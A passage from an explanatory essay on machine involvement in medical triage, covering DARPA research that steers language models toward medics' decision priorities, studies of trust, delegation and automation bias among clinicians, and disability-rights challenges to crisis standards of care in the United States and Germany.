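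Nobody has settled which attributes belong in a profile. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that there is no standard set and that the new work should find one. A related DARPA call still listed the claim that such attributes can be identified and measured as a hypothesis to validate.

### Steering a language model

Once researchers have a profile, they need a system that acts on it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) was the programme's first detailed attempt to build one with language models. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios, each built mainly around one of six attributes: utilitarianism (21 scenarios), moral desert (12), continuing care (12), risk aversion (8), fairness (6) and protocol focus (3). They labelled each option as high or low in that attribute.

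In one scenario, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is still inside, in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one patient. Keeping the robber on board rates high on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk rates low.

To steer a model towards, say, high moral desert, the researchers proceeded as follows.

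1. They wrote one instruction describing how a person with high moral desert decides, and another describing a person with low moral desert.
2. They gave the model the scenario five times with the high instruction and five times with the low one. Each time the model produced its reasons and then a choice.
3. They added a vote for each choice made under the high instruction and subtracted one for each choice made under the low instruction. The option with the highest total won.

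The subtraction matters when a model leans towards one option whatever its instructions are. Suppose a model picks an attacker three times and the victim twice under the high instruction, then picks the attacker all five times under the low instruction. If we count only the first five answers, the attacker wins. If we subtract the second five, the victim gets 2 − 0 = 2 and the attacker gets 3 − 5 = −2, so the victim wins. In the tests, repeating only the target instruction five times worked no better than giving it once, while adding the opposite instruction raised accuracy.

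Accuracy here is the percentage of choices with the label the researchers asked for. The table shows accuracy for high targets, then for low targets, each averaged over the six attributes.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction given once | Instruction plus vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
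| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

Three of the four models became much easier to steer, but Falcon hardly responded. The scenario writers had made the labels obvious to human readers, so a high figure shows that a model can follow a description of someone's priorities in a simple case, but it doesn't measure how many patients would live.

Newer models did not do better at first. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gave four general-purpose models the instruction once, without the vote, and their average accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 75.3%. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, reached 74.1%. The best models now available are well ahead of all of these and probably follow such instructions more reliably.

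Kitware built these systems, and its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method in which the language model scores each option on each attribute instead of choosing one itself. A simple calculation then selects the option whose scores are closest to the medic's profile. In an invented case, two equally injured people need treatment after a crash. One is a soldier from the medic's own unit who caused it, and the other is a stranger who was hurt pulling people out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scores treating the soldier first at 0.1 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus. It scores treating the stranger first at 0.9 for merit focus and 0.1 for affiliation focus.

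| Medic's profile (merit, affiliation) | Distance to "soldier first" | Distance to "stranger first" | System treats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | Stranger |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.92 | Soldier |

The distances are straight-line distances, so the first is √((0.1 − 0.8)² + (0.9 − 0.6)²) = 0.76. The calculation does not include how badly either person is hurt unless someone adds medical need to the attributes.

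### Whether medics choose their match

The first structured test of the idea did not support it. Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and measured how much weight each gave to saving the most lives and to survivors' quality of life. How closely a system matched a participant did not significantly predict how much the participant trusted it.

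The team then shortened the scenarios and displayed a severity score for each casualty. In the next study, matching was a predictor of trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after the team rescored the same data using a new measure of the attributes. A link that appears after rescoring is weaker evidence than one found with a method chosen beforehand, so the programme needed a new test.

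McVay and colleagues provided one. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant first answered scenarios that measured the four attributes. The researchers then showed the participant decisions from three systems: one steered to the target profile most like the participant's own, one steered to the profile least like it, and an unsteered baseline. Participants rated their trust in each system and chose which they would delegate to.

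Trust rose only modestly with the match. The correlation between the two was 0.22 when the systems matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Yet when participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

These two results are compatible because some people give everyone high ratings and others give everyone low ones, which weakens a correlation across the whole group but doesn't affect one person's choice between two systems. The 85% equals the target DARPA set in 2022 for the programme's second phase. DARPA's targets for trust were 0.3 and later 0.5 on a related statistic, the intraclass correlation, and 0.22 looks low beside either.

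However, medics had to pick one of the two systems, even if they would never let software sort casualties. The 85% shows which system medics prefer if they must delegate, but not how many would delegate if they could refuse.

The profiles seem to capture more than questionnaire answers. McVay and colleagues also tested participants in virtual reality exercises, and the measured attributes predicted the order in which participants treated casualties and whom they evacuated. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal paper on decisions with no single right answer, reports the link between matching and delegation in its title.

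British military medics tried the method in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, researchers measured participants' merit focus, their affiliation focus and the weight they gave to quality and quantity of life, first at a desktop and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a lead medic, who either shared their priorities or did not, and judged whether they would delegate to that medic. The researchers told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results.

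From the start of the programme, DARPA (2022) planned to hide from participants which decisions came from an AI. It would mix decisions from matched systems, baseline systems and a human, so that participants' feelings about machines would not affect how they judged the decisions. This makes the comparison fair, but a triage officer in a real disaster would know that the choice was between a colleague and a program, and might choose differently.

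### Trust without expertise

A medic's willingness to delegate to a system may depend mostly on whether the system agrees with the medic, which would make it weaker evidence of good decisions than if it depended on the medic's expertise. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, then showed them a system that made either the same choice as they had in a similar case or the opposite one. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 among participants recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among those recruited through Amazon's MTurk, close to the figure for military medics.

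Researchers can check whether delegation improves decisions by using a task with a correct answer. In the master's thesis *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) asked 132 participants to choose 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity. Participants had to maximise the total points while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. They could then keep their own selection or accept one from a collaborator, described as either a human or an automated system.

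None of the 66 participants whose collaborator broke the 10-point rule accepted its selection. When the collaborator followed the rule, 39 of 66 accepted, and all 39 got the best possible score. Matching worked well there because the participants and the collaborator shared the goal that Lee scored. But 38 participants had put severity first despite the instructions, several because they thought any clinic should, and they scored about 7 points below the maximum of 153. A system matched to them would have lost the same points, and whether that is a failure depends on whether Lee's goal or theirs was right. Other participants accepted a human collaborator's selection to spare the person's feelings or help their career, which are reasons unrelated to the patients.

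*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws a general distinction between choosing a path and choosing whose advice to follow. In the Moment measures how medics choose an adviser, but the measurement is incomplete because participants judged decisions the system had already made. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recommends recording what people hand over during a task, what they inspect and when they take control back. A medic who delegates readily but steps in at the first error may be supervising better than one who delegates little and checks nothing.

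### Priorities that a system should not copy

Some of the attributes are preferences that triage rules try to exclude. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a scenario in which a car has injured a thief and a bystander who tried to stop the thief. Without steering, the model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were more serious. When steered to high moral desert, it treated the bystander first because the bystander had more "moral merit". Under the programme's measure, the second choice is a success because it matched the profile, even though the thief could die as a result.

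Affiliation focus has the same problem. The First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers on every side, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Hu and colleagues themselves had listed favouring one's own group as unfair. In a civilian hospital, the equivalent might be a doctor who favours colleagues or holds smoking against a patient. The Pittsburgh policy requires the triage officer to follow its written principles, but a system matched to the officer could reintroduce such a preference. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that a system matched to someone who cares strongly about quality of life could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority.

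The programme's researchers reply, reasonably, that medics already have these preferences and that usually nobody can see them, perhaps not even the medics. A profile turns a preference into a number that a hospital can inspect before using the system. DARPA originally asked for attributes that people could understand, and Cohn and colleagues want medical doctrine to set limits that no personal profile can override. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a paper on AI systems that can reflect different people's values, notes that designers must decide which attributes to allow and may want to prohibit some. The programme also includes specialists in philosophy, law and policy.

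Constraining a profile is technically simple. In the crash example, a system matched to the medic with a profile of 0.3 and 0.8 treats the soldier first. If the hospital resets affiliation focus to zero, the distances become 0.92 for the soldier and 0.61 for the stranger, so the system treats the stranger first.

But a system corrected in this way no longer matches the medic, and medics were willing to delegate because of that match. The main evaluation compared a close match, a poor match and a baseline, so it cannot show how much medics would still trust a corrected system. Matching is easiest to defend where the rules leave a real choice, as they may when a medic must decide whether to stay with a stable patient or search for others. Two good medics could decide differently there without either discriminating against anyone. Matching is harder to defend in deciding who gets the only ventilator,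 because crisis standards exist largely to keep that decision from depending on who is on duty.

DARPA had planned to devote the second phase to mass casualty triage, the part of the programme closest to a civilian disaster. According to Kitware, that phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cyber defence, where a system might have to weigh keeping information confidential against keeping a service available. The British trials still used simulated mass casualty events. Success in cyber defence would show that matching is useful beyond medicine, but the organisation that sets the priorities there usually suffers much of the harm from a bad decision, whereas in triage the patients do. The studies tested whether the person delegating trusted the system, not whether patients would accept that person's priorities.

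## The case for machine advice and a human decision

In the most widely held view, a program estimates each patient's chance of survival and may suggest an order, and the triage officer decides. The machine does less here than it would if it applied a fixed rule or if software imitated a trusted medic. The officer weighs Maya's youth against Ruth's better odds, so the hospital doesn't have to settle such questions in advance for every possible set of patients.

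A person can also find out what the record omits. Suppose Ruth told a nurse last night that she never wants to be on a ventilator, and the nurse hasn't yet added this to her chart. A program that works from the chart and the SOFA bands would still rank her first. An officer who phones the ward learns of her refusal in a minute and gives the ventilator to Daniel.

Written guidelines need interpretation too. *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a guideline that favours younger and fitter patients, which leaves a doctor to work out how to choose between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. If an officer makes that choice, the patient's family can ask for the reasons, and the officer can change the decision and will have to answer for it.

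This case depends on the officer actually making the decision. If the officer approves whatever the program recommends, the hospital has in effect adopted the program's rule without the public debate that supporters of fixed rules want.

### Nurses with a triage tool

The best evidence for the advisory arrangement comes from three emergency departments in one American health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that predicts a patient's risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery and of admission to hospital. It uses the age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems that a nurse records when the patient arrives. Within seconds, the nurse sees a recommended urgency level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with the reasons in ordinary language, and can choose a different level.

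The team compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after, covering 170,723 visits. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, so more people could go to fast-track areas instead of waiting for a bed. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, the team attributes 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without more staff or space.

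These are useful gains, but the departments faced ordinary crowding, in which a patient given too low a priority usually waits longer and still gets treated. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, especially one that spans 2021 to 2023. Several of the researchers work for the corporate group that makes the tool. The figures cover nurses and the tool together, so they don't show how much the nurses' freedom to disagree contributed.

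Human judgment may add little to the accuracy of a machine's predictions. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked emergency nurses to predict at triage which patients would need admission. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. If that also holds for predicting survival, the reason to keep a person in charge has to be what that person knows about the patient beyond the data, or how they weigh one patient's claim against another's.

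### The TNO experiment

The advisory view is meant to preserve what researchers call meaningful human control. Under the definition Van den Bosch and colleagues adopt, people have this control when a system demonstrably responds to their moral reasons in the situation at hand. A person must be able to prevent moral violations and must accept responsibility for the result, but doesn't have to approve every action.

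The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, split the idea into three measurable parts. Subjective control is whether the person feels in charge. Normative control is whether the decisions follow official guidelines, and moral control is whether they follow the person's own values.

They tested these in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration care. Twenty-one volunteers aged 19 to 47, none of them from the medical field, played a physician in a computer simulation. In each round, 16 infected patients arrived in a rush, and the participant had to send each one to intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) or home. Everyone first did a round alone and then worked with a program in three ways, in random order:

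- Advice: the program showed statistics on earlier patients and recommended a place, and the participant decided. The researchers warned that the advice might contain errors.
- Divided caseload: the participant handed some patients to the program. It passed patients back when their scores were within half a point of each other, and alerted the participant when a shortage forced it to give someone less care than the score called for.
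- Full autonomy: the program placed all 16 patients, following instructions fixed beforehand.

In the last two designs, the program's instructions included the participant's views. The program gave each patient one to three points for severity of symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point based on the average score for five characteristics: age, fitness, profession, gender and marital status. Patients with a total of 3 got an intensive care bed, and those with a total of 2 got a ward bed. In the team's example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and health workers. An unmarried 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program sends him home.

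According to the paper's summary, the advice and divided designs gave participants more control, but participants' own ratings of control and of contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between designs. They found full autonomy less believable, and felt less moral burden under it than in any other round. The lighter burden could be a relief for an exhausted doctor, or a sign that participants had stopped treating the decisions as their own. Van den Bosch and colleagues mention an earlier study in which medical experts distanced themselves from an agent's decisions even though the researchers had told them to stay critical.

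Normative control varied between the designs. Across all rounds, only 54% of decisions followed the guidelines, partly because there were too few beds to follow them for everyone. Compliance was highest with the divided caseload, then with advice. Full autonomy did significantly worse than both and no better than participants working alone. The advice and divided designs also had the most simulated survivors, but the team doesn't claim that the health model used in the simulation is medically valid.

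The measure of moral control failed. The team scored each decision +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated. The averages were close to zero in every design, even full autonomy, where the program had those values built in. One likely reason is that each value could change a patient's score by at most 0.2 points, while one step in severity changed it by a full point. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the failure to their questionnaire, which asked for opinions on age or marital status without making participants think hard about them.

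The result on guideline compliance favours keeping a person involved, but it is weak evidence about doctors and weak evidence against more capable software. The autonomous program applied a crude points rule to one patient at a time, unlike the Sacco method, which plans for the whole group. The expert who judged compliance, an experienced ambulance nurse, didn't know how many beds were free, so a participant could lose marks for sensibly sending a very ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive care bed for someone sicker.

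### When the advice is wrong

The TNO team did not test whether participants would catch deliberately wrong advice. Other researchers have tested this with clinicians to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the starkest result, from an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated images alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

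Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect with a real system and its natural mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but the experts relied more on the program and made larger errors when it misled them.

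The usual remedy is for the AI to explain its advice, since a doctor who can see the reasoning might spot a flaw in it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a language model now well behind the best.

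| Form of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Same wrong diagnosis as the model, when it erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results overall, but radiologists who saw it repeated the model's mistakes about as often as those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Part of its advantage came from the model being right more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was not significant when they kept only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. When the model was wrong, radiologists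 did worst with the ranked list, although it resembles how doctors normally reason. This matters for triage because advice on whom to treat first would naturally be a ranked list too.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians, all of whom had had AI training, six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three other language models' assessments. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these signals (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that training alone had not been enough.

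All of these tasks had an answer that someone could check. In rationing, the doctor may never find out that the advice was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to this situation, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They told 105 physicians that an AI system had classified 60 fictitious patients as highly or poorly responsive to a new drug. The labels were false, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

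The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. At the end, they still rated the drug as more effective in the favoured group. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the favoured patients and 48% of the others would recover, so the physicians' choices produced a gap that seemed to confirm the label. Following the label at first was reasonable because they knew nothing else about the patients, but they did not correct their view after seeing 60 outcomes. A priority score could sustain itself in the same way. Patients with bad scores would go without a ventilator and die, and their deaths would seem to confirm the scores.

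Doctors also sometimes reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or similar biases in 10 of 57 studies, and excessive distrust in others. In one real-world clinic trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. This is some evidence that doctors don't simply copy what they are given, though the notes would look the same if the doctors had barely read the assessments.

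### Sixty recommendations an hour

How many errors an officer can catch depends on the time available for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, describes the limit. If V recommendations arrive in an hour and proper review of each takes L minutes, reviewers need V × L minutes to review them all. If they have less time, some of the review is only nominal.

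A hospital could reach that point quickly. Reassigning ventilators daily, as the best simulated policies did, requires reviewing every patient every day. An officer with 240 patients and a four-hour morning would have one minute for each recommendation.

In *A preliminary study of a novel emergency department nursing triage simulation*, nurses took an average of 7 minutes 44 seconds to triage a simulated patient. Checking a finished recommendation might be quicker, or slower if the officer has to look for facts missing from the chart. At the nurses' pace, one officer could review nearly eight patients an hour, so reviewing 60 patients in an hour would take about eight officers. Group discussion also takes time. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, Dutch triage teams spent an average of 56 minutes on a simulated session, and members often corrected one another's reading of the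 criteria.

Suppose that 10% of recommendations, or six an hour, contain a mistake that an expert could find, such as a creatinine result from the wrong patient. Suppose also that proper review catches 70% of these mistakes and a one-minute glance catches 10%. These rates are invented, but they show how the choices compare.

| How the hospital uses the hour | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
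| One officer spends a minute on each of the 60 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| One officer reviews 7 at random and approves the rest unseen | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| One officer reviews 7 that the program flags, which contain half the mistakes | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Eight officers review all 60 properly | 4.2 | 1.8 |

At a minute each, the officer does hardly better than someone who reviews seven charts and waves the other 53 through. The officer can also do harm. Of the 60 recommendations, 54 were right, and wrongly changing just one of them costs more than the 0.6 mistakes caught. In general, review reduces mistakes only if

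p × d > (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that the officer corrects, and f the share of right ones that the officer spoils. Here f would have to stay below about 1.1%. This counts only checkable mistakes. An officer who changes a sound recommendation for a good moral reason isn't spoiling it, though a tired officer may find the two hard to tell apart.

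Hospital managers would probably not notice the problem. They would see 0.6 corrections for every 60 recommendations and might conclude that the program is wrong 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that institutions in general learn only from the errors they detect. It also cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average.

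### Ways to keep the decision real

Supporters of the advisory view can reply that these are faults of particular designs. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identified 17 ways of dividing roles between people and language models in 113 papers, and found that the choice among them can change the model's output. Four design changes come up often in discussions of triage.

The officer could commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 American physicians to see GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, against 75% for physicians' unaided answers. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, and physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis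 and next steps, so committing first did not improve accuracy. But the reason for committing first is to protect doctors from bad advice, and the trial barely tests this because the researchers did not plant errors in the advice. The model also seemed, from the transcripts, to drift towards the physician's answer despite instructions to work independently. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should therefore run the model before giving it the doctor's opinion. Cases took more than ten minutes each in both groups, or five or six an hour.

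The program could show a range of risk instead of a single rank. If Ruth's risk of dying is somewhere between 10% and 35%, and Daniel's between 25% and 50%, the officer can see that the data barely separate them. The closest evidence comes from the trial by Qazi and colleagues, which used a traffic light to mark the recommendations physicians should doubt. The trial tested the light together with the benchmark figure, so either could have produced the gain. Half of the advice was also wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and doctors might pay less attention to a warning light in a system that seldom errs.

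Sending only close or unusual cases to the officer has the most direct support, because TNO's divided caseload did this and produced the best compliance with the guidelines. It also leaves the officer fewer cases to review. The weakness is that mistakes also occur in cases that don't look close. A creatinine result from the wrong patient can put someone so far down the list that the case looks clear, and the program would then place that person without the officer's review. If mistakes were no more common in the flagged cases than in the rest, the officer in the example would catch 0.5 an hour instead of 2.1. Spending part of the hour on a random sample of the unflagged cases would at least give an estimate of how many mistakes the flags miss.

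The last proposal is to set the system's moral instructions in advance. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that this can preserve some control when events move too fast for supervision or when the connection to the system fails. In their test, it did worse than advice or a divided caseload, but the instructions came from a short questionnaire. A state that had spent months debating its crisis standards could supply better instructions, though they still wouldn't cover Ruth's unrecorded refusal.

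The proposals work better together than alone. A hospital could set the aim in advance, let the program place the clear cases, and give each officer no more than seven difficult ones an hour. Of these studies, TNO's test of a divided caseload came closest to this arrangement, but the 21 people who played the doctors had no medical training.

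## The case against ranking patients by machine

Fixed rules, matched systems and machine advice all rank patients, and they differ mainly in who makes the final decision. Some people object to the ranking itself, or to a machine having any part in it. Disability groups object to what the scores measure and to counting the years a patient might live. Many German doctors think that no rule written in advance can replace a decision about the patient in front of them. Others raise the only one of these three objections that is specific to AI, arguing that a person has to take responsibility for choosing who lives and that a program can't.

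The American and German disputes were about triage rules, not AI. They still matter for software, because a program that applies a triage rule reproduces the rule's faults, and because some of the changes that disability groups won are hard to program.

### What disabled people objected to

Under Alabama's 2010 plan for a ventilator shortage, hospitals were to "not offer mechanical ventilator support" to patients with "severe or profound mental retardation", "moderate to severe dementia" or a severe traumatic brain injury, as quoted by the Center for Public Representation (2020), a legal advocacy group. The diagnosis alone excluded a patient, without any scoring, and the rule applied to children too. On 24 March 2020, two disability organisations complained to the Office for Civil Rights, the part of the US health department that enforces anti-discrimination law. According to the Civil Rights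 Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, they argued that the plan violated the Americans with Disabilities Act and two other federal laws.

The case took fifteen days. Alabama had published new guidelines that February, but its 2010 criteria were still on some state web pages, and HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) explains that it was unclear whether any of them still applied. The state agreed to remove links to the 2010 criteria, announce that they were not in force, and keep disability exclusions and age cut-offs out of future guidelines. The office closed the case without a finding of liability. Hospital software could also keep applying an old rule, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a web page.

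According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), the complaint against Utah alleged that the state's guidelines disqualified people with advanced neuromuscular disease, dementia, cystic fibrosis and other disabilities, and that its assessment tools gave disabled people lower priority because of conditions unrelated to surviving COVID-19. In August 2020 Utah removed the exclusions. It also told hospitals to stop considering long-term life expectancy, or how much care a patient would need and for how long, and to adjust a patient's score where a disability would distort it. Under the revised standards, patients who bring their own ventilator to hospital may keep it, and hospitals may not pressure anyone into refusing treatment.

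Arizona had already activated its crisis standards when the Arizona Center for Disability Law (2020) and its partners complained in July 2020. The state's protocol gave patients extra points, which lowered their priority, if a doctor thought they were unlikely to live another year or another five years. When several patients needed the same resource, officers could also consider who had yet to experience life's stages, which favoured the young.

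The complainants thought doctors could not make such forecasts reliably. Donna Jeffrey, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a ventilator every day, was told at seven that she would not live past 21. She was 47 when she complained. Another complainant, Joseph Zachary, was 27 and has cerebral palsy. When doctors diagnosed him as a toddler, they expected him to live about two weeks. These two cases don't show that such forecasts are wrong on average, because people who died when their doctors expected could not join a complaint.

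Their other argument holds even if the forecasts are accurate. People with psychiatric disabilities die younger partly because of the side effects of their medicines and years of poor care, and Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy than white Americans. If a hospital gives people lower priority for having fewer years left, it penalises them again for the treatment that shortened their lives. The Arc, a disability organisation, adds in *Resolution of Federal Complaint Amidst Nationwide COVID-19 Surge Raises Bar* that assumptions about disabled people's quality of life easily influence estimates of survival. For example, a doctor who thinks a life with a wheelchair and a feeding tube is barely worth living may also expect it to be short.

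The complaint gives examples of how a stable condition can raise a patient's SOFA score, and between them they cover all six organ systems.

| Organ system | What the score picks up | Stable condition that can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Low oxygen | Weak breathing after polio |
| Blood clotting | Few platelets | Rheumatoid arthritis |
| Liver | High bilirubin | Sickle cell anaemia |
| Circulation | Low blood pressure | Quadriplegia after a spinal injury |
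| Brain | Little speech or purposeful movement | Alzheimer's disease |
| Kidneys | High creatinine | Polycystic kidney disease |

Suppose Ruth, the 71-year-old with heart failure, also had polycystic kidney disease, and her creatinine had been steady at 3.6 for years. If her other organs account for her original SOFA score of 5, that reading adds three points and raises it to 8. Under the Pittsburgh bands, she drops from first place to a tie with Daniel, who wins it on age, even though her infection is no worse than before.

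An officer could correct this by scoring only the change from Ruth's usual creatinine level. But long-standing kidney disease may itself make a patient less likely to survive an infection, in which case some of the points are fair. The complainants accept this, since they want hospitals to assess "actual mortality risk". A program would need Ruth's usual level, which may be in another hospital's records, and an estimate of how much her kidney disease affects her chance of survival. A model trained on past patients might learn that a steady reading is less dangerous than a rising one, but it would have few cases to learn from if the condition was rare.

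Arizona revised its standards in May 2021 under the federal office's tenth such agreement of the pandemic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021). The changes resemble Utah's. Officers may consider only short-term survival and must assess each patient individually, according to the Center for Public Representation's *CPR and Partners Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021).

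On those terms, Ruth gets the ventilator in the original example, because she has the best chance of leaving hospital and neither her life expectancy nor Maya's youth now affects the ranking. So the American complainants did not object to ranking itself, but wanted states to rank on less information and to allow exceptions. A program could easily do the first.

### German doctors and the triage law

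When COVID-19 arrived, Germany had no law on who should get an intensive care bed. Doctors relied on non-binding recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine. Nine people, most with severe disabilities, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make parliament act because they feared that doctors would treat their impairments as signs of a poor prognosis. The court refused them an interim order in July 2020 because it saw no specific risk of a shortage then, according to its *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). On 16 December 2021 it decided in favour of eight of them.

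DIVI's recommendations already ruled out prioritising by disability, but they treated other serious illnesses and frailty as signs that intensive care was less likely to succeed. The Federal Constitutional Court thought doctors might confuse these with disability. Its summary, *The legislator must take effective measures ensuring that persons with disabilities* (2021), says the law must make doctors consider only the chance of surviving the acute illness. In the court's view, human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but parliament may still set criteria for allocating scarce care. Parliament may also require several people to make the decision together, or require better records and training. The treating doctors keep final responsibility for the medical assessment.

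Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* summarises the rules, which applied only when an infectious disease had contributed to the shortage:

- Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival.
- Disability, age and frailty could not count.
- Doctors could not take intensive care away from a patient who already had it in order to give it to another.
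- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

Fourteen doctors, backed by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, argued in court that the law interfered with their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical journal *Hessisches Ärzteblatt*, makes a broader objection. It argues that a law can never regulate triage, because each decision needs a medical assessment of the individual case together with ethics, humanity and responsibility. Anyone who believes that will probably object to a program for the same reason, since a program also follows instructions that somebody wrote before seeing the patient.

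The doctors won in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. The court found that section 5c restricted their professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the German constitution leaves the subject to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The claim about conscience failed because the doctors had described their work in general and not any particular decision. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the Bremen medical chamber (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcomed the result as a victory for doctors' freedom to choose treatment.

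The doctors' victory was narrow. The court did not examine whether the criteria were lawful, and in 2021 it had said that a legislature may set criteria. Its order to protect disabled people still stands. The states could therefore pass rules almost identical to section 5c, and the doctors would need a different argument against them.

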